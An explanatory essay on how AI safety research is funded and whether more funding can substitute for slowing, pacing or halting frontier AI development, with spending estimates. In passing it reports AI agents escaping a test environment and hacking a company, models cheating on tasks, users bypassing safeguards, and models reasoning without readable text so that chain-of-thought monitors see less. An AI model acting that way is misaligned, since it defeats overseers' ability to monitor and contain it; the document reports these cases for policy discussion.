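# Funding AI safety research while AI capabilities advance rapidly

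## What AI safety research is and who pays for it

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), evaluation (testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave) and building safeguards. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, do both. Philanthropies, governments and universities also pay for safety research, but they spend much less on it than the developers spend on capability research. AI is improving quickly and no government has stopped its development, which raises the practical question of whether spending on safety research should grow anyway and, if so, who should pay.

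### Telling safety research from capability research

One current example of safety research is work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on detecting when a model misbehaves. A common method is to read what the model writes, including the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less to read. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its internal layers, for signs of misbehaviour that don't appear in the text.

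The same company has a team called Science of Scaling, whose work is clearly capability research. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team's lead, Ted Moskovitz, described the job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Researchers in this field typically compare training runs of different sizes to predict what a much larger run will yield before anyone pays for it.

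Much other work is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the web page of the company's alignment team, lists methods and datasets for training Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Training a model to refuse to assist with a crime is safety research on any definition. Training it to be helpful also gives customers a better product, and the same researchers may do both in one training run. When safety work makes a model more useful, that is a capability spillover. The definitions above classify work by its purpose, which is hard to audit from outside. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported the company's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. Such a figure depends heavily on what the company counts as safety work.

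### Researchers, compute and access

A safety budget goes mainly on researchers, on compute and on access to frontier models.

Researchers are the easiest of these to fund in small amounts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, a global fund for independent research. The fund typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. But training a researcher takes much longer than approving a grant, so a bigger budget does not immediately produce more researchers.

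Compute is the computing power that developers and researchers need to train, study and run models. Anyone can rent it, but hardly anyone outside the industry can rent as much as a frontier developer uses. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. The whole Alignment Project fund is a little over £27 million, which would cover about six hours of that spending at the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement. The comparison is a bit unfair because a project in complexity theory needs almost no compute, though one that retrains a large model dozens of times needs a lot.

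Anthropic counts compute among the most verifiable inputs to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). This matters for policy because an outsider can check a promise of compute more easily than a promise of effort, although a count of chips does not show which of them ran safety experiments.

Access to models is harder to provide, because a funder cannot simply buy it. A developer sells answers from its released models, and sometimes the ability to fine-tune them (adjust them with further training). It does not normally sell the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and it does not sell unreleased models. Yet monitors of the kind Lindsey describes need access to the model's internals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, adds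 that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A safety researcher outside the company may therefore be studying a less capable model than the ones the company uses internally.

Developers have reasons to limit outside access. They want to protect trade secrets, and anyone who stole a model's weights could strip out its safeguards. Even when developers let outsiders in, they set the terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of autumn 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR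 kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR's access was unusually deep for the field, but readers still cannot check most of its reasoning.

In September 2026, some weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic promised outside evaluators wider access. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This would be a real change, but Anthropic would still decide whether to grant the access.

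There are two partial ways around the problem. A funder could pay to train its own frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, growing about 3.5-fold a year, which would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027. Alternatively, researchers can use open-weight models, which anyone may download, inspect and retrain. The best of these trailed the best closed models by less than a year when the report came out in February 2026. That is close enough for many questions, but less helpful for finding out whether a behaviour first appears in the newest system.

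### What each payer can and cannot fund

Frontier developers have all three inputs, so they can fund work that nobody else can. OpenAI makes this case for itself, arguing that some alignment research needs frontier models and large amounts of compute, and has to happen while the model is being built. Developers are less ready to fund work with no bearing on their next few releases. For example, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand neural networks completely, but over the past year has moved substantially towards research that could affect safety work now or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives good reasons for the move, including real incidents of misbehaviour that someone had to investigate. Some basic science continues, but the team that was best placed to pursue the long-term programme now devotes less of its effort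 to it.

When a developer pays for an evaluation of itself, outsiders also have little reason to trust that the evaluation is independent. Letting someone else distribute the money helps. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project on terms that let the UK institute choose the projects.

Philanthropies can fund people and ideas that lack customers or government support, such as a fellowship, a three-person nonprofit, or a research direction that most of the field thinks is wrong. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), began funding AI safety research when few others would. Foundations can move quickly and tolerate failure, but they cannot match an AI developer's compute budget or force a company to give outsiders access.

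Governments have that power, at least in principle, because they can pass laws. They can also fund a laboratory for decades, and they hold classified intelligence about attackers that companies lack. But they are slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that major legislation typically takes years, while the best models improve month by month. Some public institutions also struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

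Universities support this research with posts, doctoral places and researchers' time, often funded by outside grants. They are well suited to the subjects on the Alignment Project's list that are further from AI, such as game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI concedes that AI developers have no comparative advantage in many useful areas of research. But when the work needs a frontier model, universities are in the same position as other outsiders, and often have less money.

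### Why a market might pay too little

Suppose a safety technique would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. The work is worth doing because they would save $20 million in total, but no single developer will spend $10 million to save $4 million, and once somebody publishes the technique, the other four can use it for free. Economists call something like this a public good, and the usual remedy is for the beneficiaries to pay jointly or for a government to pay on their behalf. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, applies this reasoning to exploratory safety research, which has upfront costs and produces knowledge that spreads to others. It concludes that such research is probably undersupplied and that public grants remain essential.

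Knowledge leaks alone don't explain why firms would underfund safety research, because knowledge leaks out of capability research too, and nobody thinks that frontier developers are neglecting capability. The difference probably comes from who gets hurt. Customers pay for a more capable model, but the person who appears in a fake intimate image made with it is usually not a customer, and the harm does not appear in the developer's accounts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the point to AI agents that act with little supervision, arguing that a firm that deploys them without checking their work keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone. Delay makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 review, draws on economic theory that firms tend to spend too little on prevention when the consequences of a decision are years away.

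A developer that holds back a model for two more months of testing may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Each developer might prefer that they all test for longer, but none can bring that about by testing longer on its own. Governments that see AI as a strategic contest face much the same choice.

The 2025 report stated that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that its concern rested on general economic principles and studies of other industries. Underfunding is therefore a well-motivated prediction, but no one has measured it, and governments cannot tell from this evidence how large the shortfall is.

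### The case that markets already reward safety

A serious counterargument is that unsafe products are bad for business. A bank will not buy a chatbot that insults its customers, courts can award damages under existing tort and contract law, and a well-known developer has a lot to lose from a scandal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists safety among the market's failures, but it also states that reputational, legal and commercial pressures currently push frontier companies to deploy their models safely.

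*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the reply formally. One provider licenses an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for further safety training. The provider moves first, and the agencies then bargain with it over the access fee before choosing their own safety spending and competing for customers.

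An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. In this part of the market, competition therefore generally leads each agency to spend more on safety than would maximise the joint profit of the agencies and the provider.

By contrast, the provider, here a frontier developer, gains from a safer model because it can charge more for access, even if it never suffers a scandal itself. But it pays the full cost of its safety training and shares the benefit with the agencies, so it may spend too little. Tsoy also limits the analysis to smaller, frequent errors, leaves out catastrophic risks, and counts a harm only if it costs some firm money.

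The real disagreement seems to lie in that restriction. Customers, courts and reputation give companies reasonably good incentives to prevent failures that happen often, show up soon and have an obvious culprit. Those incentives are weak when harm is hard to trace through a chain of model developer, application builder and user, which is one reason liability for AI remains unsettled. They are weaker still for a disaster whose damage exceeds the company's worth, since a firm cannot lose more than it owns. People who think ordinary failures are the main danger can reasonably leave much of the funding to the market. The case for outside money is much stronger if the concern is rare and very large harms, or basic research that every developer could use free.

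### How fast capabilities are improving

METR tracks AI progress by the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the leading models' horizon doubled every four months on METR's original plot. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and concludes that the capabilities that matter for AI research are still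 improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Real work is messier than test tasks, and AI models seem to do worse on it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Models also did worse on the tasks in METR's own update that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Designing evaluations is only one safety research task, but if the weakness is general, AI will speed up the parts of capability research with checkable answers sooner than this kind of safety work, and safety budgets will have to keep paying for people.

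## Funding more safety research compared with slowing or stopping AI

AI models are improving so quickly that safety researchers may have too little time to use a larger budget. People who worry about AI therefore disagree about speed as well as money. Some would fund safety research without slowing capabilities. Others would also pace the frontier, slowing capability gains without stopping them. A stricter proposal is a pause, a temporary stop to training more capable models. The strictest is a halt, which has no end date and lifts only when the world meets stated conditions. Other researchers doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and would rather spend on ordinary resilience, such as better computer security.

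Nearly everyone who wants to slow AI development also wants more safety research. People disagree about whether funding that research can make AI safe without the extra time a slowdown would provide.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of the argument in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He thought that nobody could permanently block a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. A vaccine, for example, is much more useful if it exists before the engineered virus does. Bostrom advised holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, an approach he called differential technological development.

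For AI, the protective technology is a reliable way to align and monitor models, and it needs to arrive before models can do irreversible damage. Funders can help it arrive sooner by paying for research, while developers and governments can delay dangerous capabilities by slowing down. These options can't be compared only by how easily each gains a month, because each can affect both timelines. Slowing capabilities can delay safety work that needs capable models to study, and safety work can also advance capabilities. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He describes it as real progress on alignment that was also key to training the early AI assistants.

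In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major developer paused. The signatories also wanted public funding for technical safety research, in addition to a pause rather than as an alternative to it.

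### What the extra time would have been for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains why Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought in 2023 that a slowdown made little sense. He saw no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cheating, so researchers had little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares working with those models to researching human psychology with experiments on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

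OpenAI's history gives this some support. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI saw the first convincing results for training reasoning models in mid-2023, after the letter appeared. He says the company understood the potential of monitoring the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought, as it developed them. Six more months with GPT-4 would not have helped anyone work out that monitoring method.

Pause advocates have an answer, most of which was in the letter. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted capable new regulators. Developing protocols and regulators doesn't require a deceptive model to study, and institutions take a long time to build. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) supports their case by pointing out that the verification regimes behind earlier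 arms-control treaties took decades to build, and that AI doesn't leave that much time. On this view, an early start was valuable even if researchers could learn nothing from the models of the day.

The answer's weakness is that governments could have started on verification in 2023 without stopping any training runs. A pause might have forced them to focus on it, but it might equally have used up political support on models that turned out to be fairly harmless.

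### How the developers came to favour pacing

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. It expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would be hard to arrange, because several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change which company leads.

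On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which the AI commentator Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A day later the statement had 1,224 signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison afterwards reported 1,324. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

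It is hard to tell from the signatures what the industry as a whole thinks, because nobody surveyed the employees who didn't sign. A count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the signatories at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The request was also mild enough to attract people who disagree about what should come next. In the signatories' comments, preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe that the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

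That same summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei and others gave this as a reason for changing their minds.

In September Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted developers to strengthen both and coordinate a slowdown as needed. Anthropic had long funded work on AI's risks while building frontier models, but in his essay the same month, Amodei wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than people could understand it. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian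 states. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting focus to safety would be worth the sacrifice, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

The best argument for pacing AI development is that an initial slowdown may greatly improve safety while giving up relatively little strategic advantage. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) attributes this view to Amodei, who describes the change as going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compares it to treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. However, AI progress is harder to measure than missile numbers, and Amodei himself ranks an international speed limit among the harder agreements to reach.

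Amodei stops short of supporting a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. This is in some tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow or pause if others verifiably did. The two positions are consistent if he objects only to pausing without that assurance, but "undesirable" is a stronger word than the company had used.

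Anthropic also took two small steps on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks so it had time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve later ones. The 14-day wait is very short. The six-week delay matters more because, as Amodei says, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

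OpenAI's position is similar. The Decoder reported that it had already called for an international body that could slow AI development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They also want limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, becomes relative to humans. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, reads this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, but *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman explains that the limits would rise as confidence in safety grows.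 It therefore matters a lot who judges that confidence, because a developer that judges itself has an interest in the outcome.

### Letting capabilities run

There are still good arguments for the view that Amodei abandoned. Its practical advantage is that a single foundation or company can fund more safety research this month without anyone else's agreement, whereas a company that slows down alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one.

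Few people in the current debate think it is enough to fund more safety research without slowing AI, but several support it as the next step. Before the events of July, Mowshowitz thought it was too early to force developers to slow down and wanted them to shift resources into alignment. He believes they all massively underinvest in it, and that a company that fixed this would sell more. Grace Atwood of Anthropic signed the employees' statement with a similar reservation. In a comment that akrolsmir copied, she wrote that slowing down should mean redirecting effort towards safety research, without reducing the pace of research and development.

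More capable models can also protect people. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI. For example, a company can use its best model to find holes in critical software before attackers do. But he thinks this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The argument supports having a better model than attackers, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve that lead.

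### Pausing, and halting by treaty

People who want a pause think nobody can name a safe speed for AI development. In their view, if developers don't know how to control the next generation of models, building it more slowly only postpones the problem. They would rather stop until shared safety rules exist. When engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he called for a pause to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

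The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from misaligned AI, has gone further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Companies have already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

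Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Better algorithms can partly replace computing power, so the coalition would also restrict research that advances frontier AI. People could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues conclude that halting AI development is the only acceptable option. They argue that governments already take stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than human extinction from AI, which many experts give a chance of around 10%. They also see no sign that developers will solve alignment in time. Users can still bypass current models' safeguards with prompts, and the models still cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it.

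They acknowledge the agreement's drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Verification might leak sensitive information, and the agreement would create some opportunities for authoritarian control. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

The 10% figure summarizes expert opinion, which varies enormously. The failures of current models show that today's training methods are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence about whether several more years of well-funded research could fix those methods. Someone who thinks it probably could will find pacing sufficient, while someone who thinks it probably couldn't has a strong reason to prefer a halt.

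### Doubting the catastrophe

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise behind much of this urgency and compare AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that a laboratory may produce a new capability quickly, but businesses, hospitals and governments take years or decades to reorganise around it, which gives society time to adjust. They expect people to stay in control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restrictions on what a system can access.

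Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so aligning the model won't stop phishing, but a better email filter might. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because this concentrates power and can leave everyone else with weaker defences. They do want governments to fund research on AI's risks, with more attention to what happens after people deploy a system. Their programme is attractive because much of it would be useful even if forecasts of superintelligence are wrong.

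In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as the use of AI in war.

Gains in capability since 2025 do not by themselves refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because their argument is mainly about adoption. Anthropic agrees with part of it and expects that, for most people, bottlenecks such as long-term drug studies and fixed election dates will still set the pace of change. But some AI systems, such as those that can break into computers, can do damage before they are widely adopted. Adoption has also been very quick in AI research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. If the main danger comes from AI development itself, slow adoption elsewhere gives less protection than the essay suggests.

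### Can money stand in for time?

Two inputs are substitutes when more of one reduces the need for the other, and complements when more of one makes the other more useful. Economists have built formal models of when slowing AI is worthwhile, but simple arithmetic is enough to show that money and time can be either substitutes or complements.

Suppose a safety project would take today's team 12 months. Four of those months are sequential, because the team has to finish one experiment before it can design the next. The other eight months of work can be divided perfectly among extra people and computers. The project would take eight months with twice the resources and five months with eight times the resources, but no budget could get it down to four.

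If the next generation of models arrives in five months, a funder needs eight times the resources to finish the project before then. A one-month delay cuts that to four times, and a three-month delay cuts it to twice, so money and time are substitutes within this range. But if the next generation arrives in three months, they are complements, because extra money cannot finish the project in time unless somebody also delays the models by more than a month.

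The length of the sequential part is what matters, even though real projects don't divide so neatly. Computer scientists call this general point Amdahl's law. When you speed up one part of a process, the other parts limit the overall pace. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of the code became a new bottleneck.

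Much safety work can be done mostly in parallel. Teams can secure model weights, develop ways to track chips and test released models while capability research continues. Ten groups can try ten ideas for detecting deception at the same time. More funding therefore speeds up this work fairly directly, and funders have no reason to wait for a slowdown before paying for it.

Some safety research cannot start until a particular kind of model exists. Chain-of-thought monitoring needed reasoning models, and it may not stay useful for long. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, partly because its newer models, like Anthropic's, depend less on written reasoning. Researchers therefore have limited time to work with a model before a successor undermines their method. More funding lets them do more in that time, but extending it requires slower development.

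Other work has to wait for earlier results. A team might find that a model deceives its users, devise a fix and retrain the model. The team then has to check whether the model has stopped deceiving people or learned to hide the deception better before it can sensibly plan the next experiment. In one of the comments that akrolsmir copied, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. He expects them to eventually hit problems that need more time.

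AI may shorten some of these steps. Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents an open safety problem, which was roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. In this case, money replaced a lot of researchers' time. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the work most directly relevant to frontier safety still had to be done.

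Faster research also makes each month of delay more valuable. If AI agents let alignment researchers work several times as fast, they can do far more in six months of 2026 than they could in six months of 2023. This strengthens Amodei's case for changing his mind. But Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, a long halt to capabilities progress would also slow some of the hardest safety research. A supporter of a halt can reply that researchers should not entrust alignment research to AI systems that may themselves be misaligned.

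Anthropic's six-week delay is a small piece of evidence that time is scarcer than money. Lotz notes that the company announced it less than two weeks after its stock market debut, so it was hardly short of money. It still chose to wait, partly for security work that one might have expected it to do in parallel. This is one decision by one company, and it was also good publicity, but it is what you would expect if money alone could not buy enough progress before the next training run.

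### Whether safety funding gives cover to a race

Some critics think that safety budgets make racing look respectable. A developer with many safety researchers can reassure customers, regulators and its own staff while it trains the next model. Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company's responsible practices attract recruits and customers, leading its rivals to copy them. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the benefits don't justify the harm, because Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too and the safety standards they copy are still woefully inadequate.

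Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the employees' statement on related grounds, in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints. He thinks reassuring phrases such as "security measures" make the problem seem manageable with ordinary techniques, which he believes will be useless against AI that improves itself. Other critics doubt the companies' sincerity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think Anthropic's June proposal was a genuine call to slow down. ABC News reports that the companies and their investors stood to make money from stock market listings when their chiefs issued the September warnings.

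The companies' financial motive is weak evidence against their warnings, since a company can profit from a true warning. Their later actions are better evidence, but they are mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, but OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in early September with major gains in capability. Anthropic gave up six weeks but is still competing.

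This criticism applies most to money a developer spends on its own models, particularly when the work also improves the product. It applies much less to grants for independent researchers, who have no frontier model to sell. Their findings may still help developers, but they don't give funders or universities a reason to race.

Slowing AI development without funding safety research would waste the time gained. The halt MIRI proposes would last until researchers had solved critical alignment problems, so it might never end if nobody funded their work. A short pause without research could make things worse, because companies would keep accumulating chips and could make a larger jump in capabilities afterwards. Stopping development also doesn't automatically move effort into safety. A developer that cancels a training run frees a lot of compute, which it could use to serve more customers unless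 it were required to devote some of it to safety, as under the minimum safety shares that some people propose.

A halt would also limit the safety research it was meant to allow time for. Under MIRI's limits, researchers could study existing models, but they could not train a large new model to test whether an alignment method works at scale. Treaty negotiators would have to decide whether to allow exceptions, and every exception would make violations harder to detect.

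### Washington's opposition

Slowing AI development depends on agreement, and the US government has shown little interest in agreeing. ABC News reports that President Donald Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, and that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls demands for a slowdown fearmongering. In November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The administration fears losing the country's edge over China, and AI has been a major driver of recent economic growth.

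Its opposition is only partial, since a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already evaluates some of the companies' models. Amodei also credits the White House with an accord that encourages embedded evaluators across the industry, and with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. These steps would help outsiders see what developers are doing, but they do not limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

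Without government help, each developer has a reason to wait for the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary, and a belief that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone. Competition law may also be an obstacle, since some of the agreements Amodei wants would be legally difficult without government support. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. OpenAI can conduct its own research and impose its own delays without either, but this would not commit its rivals to do the same.

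A government that paused AI development alone could not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before another developer caught up.

Funders can support safety research before the debate over slowing AI is settled. A foundation or the British government cannot slow down an American developer, but it can pay for researchers and compute now. If a slowdown comes later, those researchers will be ready to use the extra time.

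## Spending records of AI safety research

Nobody publishes a total for global spending on AI safety research. Foundations list many of their grants, governments publish budgets, and Anthropic has released a figure for a single week. Estimates range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, mostly because the people who make them count different things.

According to their own lists and announcements, five large philanthropic funders gave roughly $535 million to AI safety research in 2025. Frontier developers may well spend more, but they publish so little about their spending that outsiders can only guess.

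### What Anthropic's 6% counts

In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements of AI development inside the company, including one of how it divides its compute. In that measurement, safety accounted for 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

Anthropic's count left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety's share would be higher under a broader definition. Anthropic also reported that safety made up about 12% of the research and development that AI itself carries out.

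Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's effort. For example, if 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers work on safety and mostly run small experiments while the others train enormous models, safety could have 20% of the researchers and 6% of the compute. Both figures would be accurate, so the laboratory could cite the higher one and its critics the lower one.

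A single week is also a small sample. If a developer starts a large training run that doubles its research compute, a 6% safety share falls to 3% even though the safety teams' work has not changed. Postponing the run would likewise raise the share without any extra safety work. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate the pace of frontier development. Using the safety share as a target would require measuring it over a longer period and also tracking the absolute amount of safety compute.

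Public figures allow only a rough guess at what 6% means in dollars. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a Financial Times report that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in July. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from a company filing that compute cost 58% of revenue in the third quarter. These figures imply that Anthropic spends about $38 billion a year on compute, if the 58% covers research as well as serving customers.

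The filing figure does not show how much of the compute went to research and development. If the share was a quarter, 6% of it would be worth about $570 million a year; if it was two thirds, about $1.5 billion. Either way, one company's safety compute would cost more than the five philanthropic funders gave in 2025, even excluding salaries. The estimate is extrapolated from one week to a whole year and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it suggests that totals based only on grants miss a large part of the spending.

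### What other developers disclose

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that has published the share of its research compute that goes to safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division do not seem to have released a comparable figure for actual use, although OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment.

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives estimates for those four developers and Anthropic. These combine compute for research, training and inference (running finished models), so they don't show how much goes to safety.

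Before Anthropic's disclosure, estimates of safety spending were usually based on headcount. One estimate from 2023 multiplied the likely size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs. It gave a combined total of about $32 million a year for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The guesses for team size were wide, such as 10 to 40 people at Anthropic and 5 to 20 at OpenAI. This method misses most spending on compute, an omission that probably mattered less in 2023 than it does now.

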